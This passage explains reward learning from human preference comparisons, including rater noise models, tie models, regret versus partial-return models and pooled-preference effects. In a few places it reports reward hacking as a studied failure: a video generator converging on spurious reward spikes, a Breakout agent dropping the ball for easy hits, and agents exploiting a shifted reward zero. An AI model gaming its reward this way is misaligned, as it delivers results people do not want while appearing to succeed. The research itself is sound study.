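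Lee and colleagues trained two algorithms, PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the error-free, skipping and tying raters, but often badly from the noisy and mistaken ones. The noisy rater follows exactly the formula used to train the reward network, so its errors often impaired learning even though they were modeled correctly.

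Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) repeated some of these comparisons in *RIME* and published the numbers. The table gives their results for PEBBLE, averaged over five runs, as total true reward for walking and success rate for hammering.

| Task | Error-free | Tying | Skipping | Short-sighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 |
| Four-legged walking | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 |
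| Hammering a nail | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% |

The short-sighted rater gives 65% of the total weight to the last ten steps of a 50-step clip. It can therefore prefer a robot that falls early and recovers to one that walks steadily but stumbles at the end. The rater repeats these errors when shown the same pair again, so neither softmax noise nor lapses describe them. The errors did limited damage in these tasks, which makes sense for walking, because a walking robot looks much the same at the end of a clip as at the beginning. On an easy button-pressing task, PEBBLE succeeded 99.8% of the time with this rater.

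### Training on wrong answers

Lee and colleagues also tried to protect PEBBLE from mistaken answers, but found almost no gain. They cite the 2017 correction as the basis for their method, but they applied its 0.9 and 0.05 to the rater's answer instead of the prediction, so an answer of (1, 0) became (0.95, 0.05). This is label smoothing, a standard technique for classifiers, and its effect is quite different from that of the 2017 correction.

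| Training rule | Loss for a wrong answer at a gap of 5 | Pull of that answer | Best-fitting gap if 5% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 5.01 | 0.99 | 2.94 |
| Smoothed labels | 4.76 | 0.94 | 2.25 |
| Corrected prediction | 2.88 | 0.11 | no limit |

Label smoothing reduces the influence of a mistaken answer by only 5%. It also penalises large gaps even when every answer is right, because the loss for a smoothed answer is lowest at a gap of 2.94. The 2017 correction allows large gaps and gives less weight to answers that contradict them. The negative result from B-Pref is therefore evidence against label smoothing, but not against the 2017 correction.

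Cheng and colleagues tested label smoothing too, along with stronger remedies. Their own method, RIME, uses the loss to detect wrong answers. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors, so an answer that still has a high loss after some training is suspect. If every right answer has a loss of at most $\rho$, the network gives each of them a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. A wrong answer then has a probability of at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$, and its loss is at least

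$$-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, for example, every wrong answer has a loss of at least 2.35. RIME ignores answers whose loss is above a threshold of this kind. It raises the threshold when the losses vary a lot, because the agent keeps reaching new situations in which right answers also have high losses. It reduces this allowance as training goes on. If the loss exceeds 6.9, which means the network gave the answer a probability below 0.001, RIME reverses the answer and trains on it.

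This only works if the reward network is already roughly accurate. An untrained network would reject answers almost arbitrarily and then learn from the ones it kept. Cheng and colleagues therefore first train the network to predict a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agent also uses this bonus to explore before the first comparison.

The RIME paper compared RIME with four other methods, all added to PEBBLE, on synthetic answers, 30% of which were flipped. Two of the methods change the loss. Mean absolute error makes the loss proportional to one minus the model's predicted probability of the rater's answer. The truncated loss keeps only the first four terms of the series for the logarithm, which limits the loss on any answer to about 2.08. The other two methods are label smoothing and a rule that drops the answers with the highest loss.

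| Method | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Pressing a button | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE alone | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| Truncated loss | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
| Dropping high losses | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

RIME had the best average on all four tasks, but its lead over dropping high-loss answers was negligible on four-legged walking, where the results of both methods varied widely from run to run. The dropping rule also had an advantage that an engineer would not normally have, because it discarded up to 30% of the answers, exactly the share that was wrong.

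This comparison did not include the 2017 correction, which resembles the two modified losses more than label smoothing because all three nearly eliminate the influence of a wrong answer when the gap is large. Unlike label smoothing, both losses helped on every task. This suggests that the correction would also have helped, though perhaps less with a setting of 10% when 30% of the answers are flipped.

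None of these methods restores the lost information. When Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on two-legged walking with 500 answers, its score fell from 909 with 10% of the labels flipped to 493 with 30% flipped. Doubling the number of answers to 1,000 raised the score to 741.

The RIME team also recruited five students with no background in robotics and told them only that the one-legged robot should do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with the reward function that the 2017 team had written by hand for this task. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 of these answers, while PEBBLE did much worse. The 40% is an upper estimate of carelessness, because some of the disagreements may have been reasonable opinions. The 2017 team thought that their handwritten function produced a less elegant backflip than human judgements did. Reliability may also have differed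 between students, which a single error rate doesn't show.

*Residual Reward Models* instead limits how far the answers can change the reward. An engineer or a language model writes a rough reward function, or another algorithm extracts one from demonstrations. The network then learns a correction to it, between −1 and 1 for each step. On the button-pressing task with 10% flipped labels, an existing method, MRN, succeeded 16% of the time, and versions with a starting reward succeeded 47% to 99% of the time. With 15% flipped labels, MRN fell to 2% and the others to 29% to 49%.

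The damage from a given error rate depends on the rest of the system. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, PEBBLE alone pressed the button successfully 93% of the time with 10,000 answers, 10% of them flipped. A starting reward helps only if somebody can supply one, which is not the case in the tasks where reward learning is most useful.

Work from 2026 has begun to treat answers individually. Horter and colleagues lower β for comparisons that a language model flags as possibly biased. This reduces the influence of a doubtful answer before the reward network has learned to predict it, whereas RIME and the 2017 correction both rely on the network's own predictions to identify doubtful answers.

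### Why a tie can be worth more than a choice

In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the tying and skipping raters sometimes produced better agents than the error-free rater, especially on hard tasks such as four-legged walking. Cheng and colleagues' results for PEBBLE show the same pattern, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. MRN showed no such benefit on four-legged walking, and at hammering it scored 67% with the error-free rater and 44% with the tying rater.

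Ties could help because they indicate that two clips have similar returns, and forced choices supply this information about size only indirectly. Without a tie option, an error-free rater has to pick a winner however small the difference in returns. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, a clip worth 10 then loses to a clip worth 11 in the same way as it loses to one worth 100.

Enduro awards points continuously as the car moves, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a single point. The synthetic rater of Ibarz and colleagues had no tie threshold and declared a winner even in these cases. Their reward network never learned such fine distinctions, and its loss stayed at more than four times the theoretical minimum. It did learn about important events such as crashes, and the agent played well.

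A reward model learns little when too many comparisons are ties. Christiano and colleagues noted that two Atari clips often tie because neither contains any points, and that these ties were informative as long as they were not too common.

### Giving ties their own probability

The 2017 system stores a tie as (0.5, 0.5), or half a vote for each clip. This is simple, but it doesn't distinguish agreement that two clips are equal from disagreement about which is better. The loss is the same whether ten raters call a pair a tie or five strongly prefer one clip and five the other. The 10% correction also weakens the effect of ties. At a predicted gap of 5, the loss gradient pushing the gap toward zero is 0.49 under the plain softmax but only 0.05 under the corrected formula.

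Statisticians have long had models in which a tie is an answer with its own probability. In the model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, the rater compares two noisy impressions, as in Thurstone's account, but declares a winner only if they differ by more than a fixed amount. With Gumbel noise and a threshold of $\ln\theta$, where $\theta$ is greater than 1, the probabilities are

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + \theta e^{R_B}}, \qquad P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{R_B}}{\theta e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

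and the probability of a tie is whatever remains. Setting $\theta$ to 1 gives back the softmax.

Davidson's model of 1970 instead adds the tie to the softmax as a third option, whose reward lies halfway between those of the two clips plus a constant $\ln\nu$:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\, e^{(R_A+R_B)/2}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B} + \nu\, e^{(R_A+R_B)/2}}$$

This preserves Luce's axiom. Among the answers that name a winner, the odds of A over B are still $e^{R_A - R_B}$, whereas in Rao and Kupper's model they are more lopsided. The table compares the two models with $\theta = 5$ and $\nu = 4$. With these values, two thirds of answers are ties in both models when the clips are equally good.

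| Gap | Rao-Kupper: better clip, tie, worse clip | Davidson: better clip, tie, worse clip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17%, 67%, 17% | 17%, 67%, 17% |
| 1 | 35%, 58%, 7% | 26%, 64%, 10% |
| 3 | 80%, 19%, 1% | 51%, 46%, 3% |
| 5 | 97%, 3%, 0.1% | 75%, 25%, 0.5% |

Ties disappear much more slowly in Davidson's model as the clips become more unequal. An engineer could choose between the two models by checking how often raters call a tie on clearly unequal pairs.

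### Ties in reward models for generated video

Tie models have become useful for training systems that generate video from a text prompt. For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues collected 182,000 comparisons between videos from 12 such systems. Professional annotators separately chose a winner or a tie for visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt. The reward model gives each video one score per criterion, whereas the 2017 network adds up rewards over time.

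Liu and colleagues used Rao and Kupper's formula with $\theta = 5$, a value they chose by experiment. The paper misprints the probability for one of the two videos, with $\theta$ multiplying the wrong term, so the three probabilities as printed do not add up to 1. They compared this tie model with a plain Bradley-Terry model on held-out videos. The plain model often gave clearly different scores to videos that annotators had called a tie. The tie model kept these scores close together and still separated the clear winners from the losers.

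The gradients explain this. When the scores differ by 3, a tie pulls them together with a strength of 0.79 in Rao and Kupper's model, compared with 0.45 when it counts as half a vote each way. Choosing the better video pushes them apart with a strength of 0.20, compared with 0.05 under the softmax, because a clear choice implies that the difference exceeded the threshold. However, the plain model's loss leaves out ties, so the comparison mainly shows that ties contain useful information, some of which half votes might also have captured.

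*SoliReward* (2025) argues that ties also protect against reward hacking, in which a system earns high rewards for results that people don't like. A reward model that learns only from wins and losses can develop isolated spikes of very high reward, and a video generator trained on it then converges on them. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same tie model as Liu and colleagues, with the same threshold parameter of 5.

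Fixing the threshold parameter means assuming how wide annotators' range of ties is relative to the noise in their judgements. Annotators who are reluctant to press the tie button would need a smaller value.

A tie model also doesn't solve the problem of careless answers. At a gap of 5, Rao and Kupper's formula with $\theta = 5$ gives the worse clip a probability of 0.13%, so a slip has a loss of 6.6, compared with 5.01 under the plain softmax. An engineer who expects both ties and slips also needs to add a chance of random answers to the tie model, spread over the three possible answers.

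## Whether people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards

The 2017 formula assumes that raters judge each clip by the total reward inside it. It leaves out how good the situation was when the clip began and what was likely to happen after it ended. Corrections for lapses and ties change how the model treats a rater's answer, but they don't change this assumption.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with two cars. The first drives at high speed towards a brick wall, and its clip ends just before the crash. The second is about to hit the wall when its clip begins, but it turns away and is only scraped. If the reward is −100 for a crash, −5 for a scrape and 0 for ordinary driving, the partial returns are 0 for the first car and −5 for the second. The softmax therefore predicts that 99.3% of raters will prefer the first car, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer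 the second.

Partial return also does not reflect most of what happens in games that give a reward only at the end. If the only reward in chess is for winning, a clip in which a player blunders the queen has the same partial return as a clip of brilliant play, as long as neither contains checkmate.

### Regret and the change in expected return

Both examples depend on the state value, which is the total reward expected from a state onward if the agent acts optimally. The *change in expected return* is the reward inside the clip plus the state value at its end, minus the state value at its start. In the table, we assume that the first car can no longer avoid the crash when its clip ends and that the second could not have done better than a scrape.

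| Clip | Value at start | Reward in clip | Value at end | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The second car now comes out far ahead. It lost 5, but that loss was already unavoidable.

State values also give an exact formula for regret, the expected return that the agent's decisions gave up. If $V^*(s_t)$ is the state value at step $t$ and $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected return from taking action $a_t$ there and acting optimally afterwards, then

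$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

Under the regret model, which keeps the logistic function, the clip with less regret is more likely to win.

When every action has a certain outcome, $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ equals the reward at step $t$ plus the state value at the next step. The state values in the middle of the clip then cancel, leaving

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - V^*(s_T) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

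This is the change in expected return with the sign reversed, so the two measures rank clips in the same way, but they can differ when luck affects the outcome. For example, a lottery ticket that costs 2 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 1,000 loses 1 on average, so the best decision is not to buy it.

| Clip | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket and wins | +998 | 1 |
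| Buys a ticket and loses | −2 | 1 |
| Does not buy | 0 | 0 |

A rater who judges by the change in expected return will almost always prefer the winner to the person who didn't buy, while one who judges by regret has a 73% chance of preferring the person who didn't buy. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the design of the interface can influence which they do.

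Judging by partial return is easiest, because the rater only has to notice what happens on screen. To judge the change in expected return, the rater must also estimate how good the situation is at both ends of the clip, as a chess player evaluates a position. To judge by regret, the rater must know the odds and the best available action at every step, and disregard the actual outcome. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that judging by regret is less realistic when the rater has little expertise.

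The choice between the three doesn't always matter. Partial return gives the same probabilities as regret if outcomes are certain and both clips start in the same situation and run to the end of the task, because the start values are then equal and the end values are zero. The probabilities can differ in practice because raters see excerpts, which may start in different situations or stop before the task ends.

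### The delivery experiment

To find out which quantity people use, Knox and colleagues needed raters whose reward function they already knew. They recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and taught them the delivery game with the van and the sheep. They gave the rewards in US dollars and asked participants to maximise the van's financial result. Each journey ended with a gain or loss of $50. Each move also cost $1 on ordinary road or $2 on brick, a coin gave back $1, and a roadblock cost another $1. Participants drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two of these rules, then played two rounds on the 10-by-10 map used for the comparisons.

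Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips, answering "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. They also removed 58 people who did poorly on a test of the rules, and another 35 who at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. This left 50 people and 1,812 answers.

The researchers designed the game so that people could easily recognise bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most squares. This made the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that raters can tell optimal decisions from suboptimal ones.

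The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could calculate every clip's partial return and regret and see which predicted the answers better. Each model had one adjustable number, the scale of the rewards. The researchers fitted it to nine tenths of the answers and measured the cross-entropy loss on the remaining tenth, then repeated this until every answer had been held out once. The last column of the table converts the mean loss into $e^{-\text{loss}}$, a typical probability that the model gave to the actual answer.

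| Model | Mean loss per answer | Typical probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.573 | 0.56 |
| Freely fitted weights | 0.548 | 0.58 |

The regret model did better than partial return, but neither predicted individual answers well. Partial return had the same loss as a model that always gives one of the clips a 69% chance of being preferred and is right 69% of the time. For the regret model, the figure is 74%.

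Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because even a perfect model has a loss of at least 0.693 on an answer of "same". People also disagree with one another, and the same person can answer the same pair differently. Without knowing how often the same pair would get the same answer, nobody can tell how close the regret model came to the best possible prediction.

The small difference between the models adds up over 1,812 answers to a total loss about 85 lower for the regret model. The full set of answers is therefore $e^{85}$ times as probable under regret as under partial return. This ratio overstates the evidence because it is calculated as if the answers were independent, although only 50 people gave them and many concerned the same pairs. Still, the data clearly favour regret over partial return in this game.

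Knox and colleagues also tried adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. To their surprise, this did not lower the loss of any model, possibly because the tests of understanding had already removed most careless participants.

### The effect of where a clip starts and ends

The lower loss could have another cause, so Knox and colleagues also tested directly whether the situations at the start and end of a clip affect people's choices. They examined two groups of pairs, those in which the left clip's partial return was exactly $1 lower than the right clip's and those in which it was exactly $2 lower. If only partial return mattered, the probability of choosing the left clip would be the same for every pair in a group. Instead, participants were more likely to choose a clip the more its state value improved relative to the other clip's. The rank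 correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups (p < 0.0001).

The model with freely fitted weights adds up the state value at the start, the partial return and the state value at the end, each multiplied by a weight chosen to fit the answers. These weights show how much each part counted. The weights below are scaled so that partial return has a weight of 1.

| Model | Start value | Partial return | End value |
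|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to the answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

Participants gave the value of a clip's final state almost as much weight as the rewards in the clip, but they gave the value of its starting state only about half the weight that the regret model assumes. Suppose two vans both take the best route for three steps at equal cost, but one is in a better position throughout, with state values $10 higher at the start and at the end. Both clips have zero regret, so the regret model predicts an even split. The fitted weights predict that 80% of answers will favour the van in the better position.

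### What the agents learned

Predicting people's answers better is useful mainly if it leads to a better agent. Knox and colleagues therefore hid the true rewards, used each preference model to learn a reward function from the human answers, and calculated how well the best policy for the learned rewards would do in the original game.

Learning with regret is harder to compute because regret depends on the best play under the reward function that the system is still learning, so every adjustment to the rewards also changes the state values. To avoid solving the whole game again each time, the researchers prepared a library of policies for different reward functions, leaving out any that were optimal for the true one. For each policy, they calculated how many moves, coins, roadblocks and so on the van could expect from every square. Multiplying these counts by the current reward estimates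 gives the value of each policy, and the highest value in the library approximates the state value. This is practical for a small grid, but choosing suitable policies for a complex robot is much harder.

The researchers split the human answers into equal groups, varying the group size, and learned a separate reward function from each group. With groups of about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model almost always scored slightly higher. With groups of 18 to 91 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, but the difference in scores was not statistically significant at the smallest size.

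The researchers collected some of the data behind these results specifically to help the partial-return model. The first round of collection supplied 79% of the answers. With those alone, partial return produced a policy that scored −12.7 and regret produced one that scored 0.999, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1. The comparisons added later included some clips that continued after the van's journey had ended. When the researchers removed only the pairs with those clips, partial return's score fell back to −12.7.

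So the collapse came from the unknown zero point of the reward scale, not from a failure to model how people judge clips. The difference in loss is therefore better evidence about human judgement than the difference in driving.

### How far the result carries

The main limitation is that the clips are short. Three moves on ordinary road cost $3, while the state value at the end of a clip can reflect a delivery worth $50. Longer clips contain more of the events that matter, so their start and end states should usually count for less. Knox and colleagues found some support for this in simulations where each model learned from answers it had generated itself. The regret model led to better policies with short clips, but the two models did about equally well with 20-step clips and error-free answers. Christiano and colleagues used clips of 15 to 60 steps.

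The researchers also chose many pairs on which partial return and regret predict different winners. This makes the models easier to distinguish, but the average loss might be quite different for pairs cut at random from an agent's behaviour. The participants could also see the whole map and knew what everything on it was worth. Someone who watches a robot for a second and a half has much less information for predicting what will happen next.

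The experiments of Christiano and colleagues (2017) hint that ordinary raters judging longer clips take into account rewards they expect later. At Enduro, human answers produced a better driver than the game's score did. The raters rewarded progress towards overtaking, which raises the state value before the agent has passed any car. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) interprets the 2017 results as a sign that the learned rewards included these expected rewards.

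But the raters might have liked fast driving for its own sake. Nobody had taught them a reward function, so we can't tell from their answers whether they valued getting closer in itself or expected the car to pass. The difference matters for training. The Breakout agent of Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ball to get easy hits because its network rewarded hits in themselves. If the network had treated hits only as a step towards points, the agent would have lost more by dropping the ball than it gained from the next hit.

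### When the network learns advantages instead of rewards

If people judge by regret, it is odd that systems based on partial return have worked so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. The *optimal advantage* of an action is

$$A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$$

The advantage is zero for the best action in a situation and negative for any other. The regret of a clip is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. The regret model therefore adds up one number per step and applies a logistic function to the difference between the two clips' sums, just as the partial-return model does. If people judge clips by regret, an engineer who runs the 2017 training procedure on their answers will get a network that approximates the advantage, and will then give its output to the agent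 as a reward.

Surprisingly, this can help. In the earlier grid example, the robot gets a true reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal.

| Move | True reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One step closer to the goal | −1 | 0 |
| Against a wall, without moving | −1 | −1 |
| One step farther away | −1 | −2 |

With the true reward, all three moves look the same until the robot has found the goal and learned how far away it is. With the advantage as the reward, the next reward already shows which move is best. No sequence of moves can earn more than zero in total, and the robot earns zero by always taking the best move, so the optimal policies are the same as before for any discount factor.

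This change to the reward is potential shaping with the state value as the potential. Andrew Ng and colleagues recommended that potential in 1999 because it leaves the agent little to learn. Knox and colleagues found that on 100 small grid worlds, a standard algorithm learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward, even when the advantage was estimated from 100,000 synthetic comparisons.

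Comparisons of equally long clips leave the zero point of the rewards arbitrary, which can again cause problems. If the network adds 1.5 to each number in the table, a step towards the goal earns 1.5, a step away earns −0.5 and pushing against a wall earns 0.5. Reaching the goal from five steps away then earns 7.5 in total and ends the episode, so the robot can earn more by pushing against the wall forever. An error of 0.5 would be harmless, because pushing against the wall or stepping back and forth would still lose an average of 0.5 per step.

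A negative constant can be just as harmful when the agent is supposed to keep going. For a robot on permanent patrol, the correct advantage of each good step is zero. If the network subtracts 0.5 from every step, the accumulated losses eventually exceed even a large one-time penalty for ending the episode, so the robot does better by ending it.

The 2023 preprint of the same paper tests this explanation by looking at loops, which are sequences of moves that end where they began. The agent will avoid ending the task if the best loop has a positive total reward, because it can collect reward indefinitely, but will end the task if every loop has a negative total. The researchers compared two ways of using each learned network. One treats the output as a reward and finds the policy with the highest return, while the other takes the action with the highest output in each situation. Adding a constant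 to the outputs does not affect the second method, because it raises them all equally.

The two methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the best loop's total correctly predicted which method would do better. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal. Large failures were therefore uncommon in these small worlds, but nobody has worked out what determines the sign of the best loop's total in advance.

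A partial remedy is to show raters some clips that continue past the end of the task, and to fix the reward for those extra steps at zero. The answers then provide information about whether an ordinary step is better or worse than nothing. In 30 grid worlds, this moved the highest output in each situation closer to the correct value of zero, especially with more answers, but not all the way. The remedy also assumes that raters place no value on the time after the end, which would be wrong if, for example, finishing one job frees a robot to start another.

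Taking the action with the highest output avoids both the pitfall and the extra training, but it is safe only if raters judge by regret. If they judge by partial return, the network has learned ordinary rewards, and the agent would choose the largest immediate reward regardless of what follows. Using the output as a reward can work in either case.

The preferences in these experiments all came from programs that followed the regret model. The experiments therefore show why the usual method could succeed if people judge by regret, but they don't show that this is why it has succeeded. An advantage also depends on the environment in which the raters judged it. If someone moves the goal, a network that has learned to reward steps to the left will keep rewarding them, whereas the true reward of −1 per step would still lead the robot to the new goal.

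Knox and colleagues apply the same reinterpretation to chatbots. In the systems they discuss, raters compare single replies, and the training treats each reply as if nothing came after it, even though a conversation usually continues. This is hard to justify if the network's output is a reward, but if the output is an advantage, choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct, because the advantage already accounts for what is likely to follow.

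### When raters misjudge what happens next

The regret model assumes that raters know how to play optimally, but people often want help from a machine because they don't. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly. A rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers a clip in which the robot moves to the left edge. If a system assumes that the rater judges by regret, and correctly models the grid as not wrapping around, it can explain this choice only by inferring that the rater assigns a large reward to the left edge.

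Their alternative is the *bootstrapped return*, which is the partial return plus the rater's own estimate of what will follow:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The system learns both $V$ and the reward function from the rater's answers, so $V$ is not the true state value and can be as wrong as the rater is. In the example, the left edge gets a high $V$ because the rater thinks it is close to the treasure, while the reward stays on the treasure itself. Similarly, someone who prefers chess clips in which the opponent loses a queen may care only about winning, and the model can represent the capture as a sign of a likely win.

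The system can separate the two functions because a reward counts wherever it occurs in a clip, while $V$ counts only for the situation where the clip ends. If two clips end in the same situation, $V$ cancels and the answer depends only on rewards.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation can work even when the rater's beliefs are wrong. They assume that the rater imagines the future unfolding according to one fixed set of rules, and that in the long run this imagined future looks the same wherever it starts. Under these assumptions, if a reward function and an estimate $V$ together reproduce all the rater's preferences between clips, the reward function alone gives the rater's preferences between endless futures. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change these preferences, because the futures never end.

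In a test on a 5-by-5 grid, two simulated raters both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed that the grid wrapped around. Their answers differed, yet the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the range between the lowest and highest reward. That is a lot for 25 squares, given that Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human answers for an Atari game. Learning was slower when the rater's estimates of the future were larger, because they outweighed the rewards, and faster when both clips ended on the same square.

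The bootstrapped return model can also learn the right rewards when people actually judge by partial return, because it can learn a $V$ of zero everywhere. A model that assumes partial return has no $V$ to adjust, so it will generally learn the wrong rewards from people who judge by bootstrapped return.

SP3O, the method that Assmus and colleagues published in August 2026, estimates future rewards differently. Its raters need to know only roughly how the agent they are watching will continue, not how an ideal agent would. Suppose a robot that has never learned to open doors stands in front of a closed one. An ideal agent would do well from there, but a rater who has watched the robot fail many times expects little reward. SP3O scores the clip by its discounted rewards plus this expectation, and allows the expectation to be wrong by up to a fixed amount in either direction.

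SP3O collects several answers about each pair of clips and estimates the difference in score from the share that favours the first clip, without training a reward network. If 8 out of 10 answers favour the first clip, the estimated difference is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. The method then makes the actions in the better clip more likely, in proportion to this difference. Unanimous answers would imply an infinite difference, so the calculation needs a limit or some smoothing.

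| Model | What counts besides the rewards in the clip | What the rater needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Nothing | Nothing more |
| Regret | How far each decision fell short of the best one | The best actions and the odds |
| Bootstrapped return | The rater's own estimate of what follows | Nothing that has to be correct |
| SP3O | What the agent shown is likely to achieve next | Roughly how that agent behaves |

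The last two models ignore how good the situation was at the start of the clip. In the delivery experiment, participants gave the start about half the weight that the regret model assumes, so their answers fall between regret and bootstrapped return. Knox and colleagues also learned reward functions from these answers. At every dataset size, the regret model did at least as well as a model that adds the true value of the clip's final state but ignores the start. Bootstrapped return would have used the participants' own estimates of what came next, so this was not a full test of it.

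### Whether every moment counts equally

Apart from the discounting in SP3O, these models give every step in a clip the same weight. People often don't weight every moment equally when they judge their own experiences. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, the volunteers did the same for a minute, then kept the hand in for another half a minute while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, which contained more pain but ended less painfully.

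Judging a video of a robot is a different task, and comparing clips of the same length can't reveal whether raters neglect duration. Raters could still give too much weight to the ending, like the short-sighted synthetic rater of Lee and colleagues. The delivery game would allow a simple test with two clips in which the van starts on the same square and finishes on the same square. The van passes a coin and then a roadblock in one clip, and passes them in the opposite order in the other. The clips have equal partial returns and equal regret, so neither the partial-return model nor the regret model could explain a consistent preference for the clip where the coin comes last.

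A rater may also base the whole judgement on one moment. Suppose a robot spills a little water at each of three steps, for rewards of −1, −1 and −1. Another spills nothing for two steps and then a larger amount at the last, for rewards of 0, 0 and −2. The second robot has the higher partial return, so the softmax gives it a 73% chance of being preferred, but a rater who remembers only the worst moment will choose the first.

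*Preference Transformer* (2023), by Kim, Park and colleagues, lets the network learn such weights. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, takes the whole clip as input and produces a reward and a weight for each step. The softmax then compares the clips' weighted sums of rewards. Kim and colleagues trained the model on real human preferences and report that it solved control tasks on which earlier reward models failed. They also found that the largest weights tended to fall on critical events.

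In their model, the reward at each step can depend on everything that has happened in the clip so far. The 2017 reward network takes only four consecutive screen images as input, so it can't represent a rule such as "opening the chest is good only if the robot picked up the key first", unless the key is visible on screen. If raters follow this rule, the network will give the chest a middling reward whether or not the robot has the key. An engineer who knows the rule can add a marker for the key to the observation, but reward learning is most useful when nobody has written the rules down.

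*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) learns history-dependent rewards using networks that carry memory between steps. The networks are trained only on a total score for each run, from which they infer how each step contributed. They reconstructed the rewards accurately on several simulated tasks. However, the scores came from known formulas, so the experiments don't measure how often people's judgments depend on history.

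Greater flexibility also makes the results harder to interpret. In a clip where a car fails to brake in time, the regret model assigns nearly all the regret to that moment, even though it gives every step the same weight. A transformer trained on the same answers could put a large weight on the failure to brake and predict the answers as well as the regret model does. Its success would be evidence that the plain sum of rewards is wrong, but not that people weigh moments unequally.

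## Raters who disagree, share a bias or cannot see what matters

Collecting more answers reduces the effect of chance on the learned reward, but it doesn't help when raters want different things, all make the same error, or need to see something the video leaves out. In those cases, more answers only fit the network more closely to the wrong reward.

### One reward function for many people

Suppose 100 people compare clips A and B. For 60 of them A is 3 units of reward better, and for the other 40 B is 10 units better. Everyone follows the softmax exactly. People in the first group choose A 95.3% of the time and people in the second group almost never do, so A wins 0.6 × 0.953, or 57.2%, of the pooled answers. A reward network fitted to these answers puts A ahead by ln(0.572/0.428), or 0.29. But averaged over the 100 people, B's reward is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3, or 2.2.

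Some softmax always matches the pooled answers for a single pair of clips, but there may be none that does so for three. For example, if 60% of raters like A 3 units more than M and M 3 units more than B, while the other 40% like A 10 units less than M and M 10 units less than B, then A beats M in 57% of the pooled answers, and M beats B in 57%. The odds multiply under the softmax, so A should beat B 64% of the time. The actual figure is 59.9%, and it could never exceed the majority's 60% share, however far apart the clips were.

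Answers pooled across raters can form a cycle even when no individual rater's preferences do. For example, a third of raters might rank three clips A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B, with neighbouring clips 2 units of reward apart. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 59% of the answers. The best-fitting softmax gives all three clips the same reward, although no group values them equally.

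### What the pooled reward measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but is missing from the data, such as who gave it. They prove that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. This agrees with the earlier result that, in balanced comparisons, the softmax ranks clips by how often they won.

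A third clip can reverse the order in which Borda count ranks two others. Suppose that 60% of people rank the clips A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and that nobody makes mistakes.

| Clip | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 120% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 140% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 40% |

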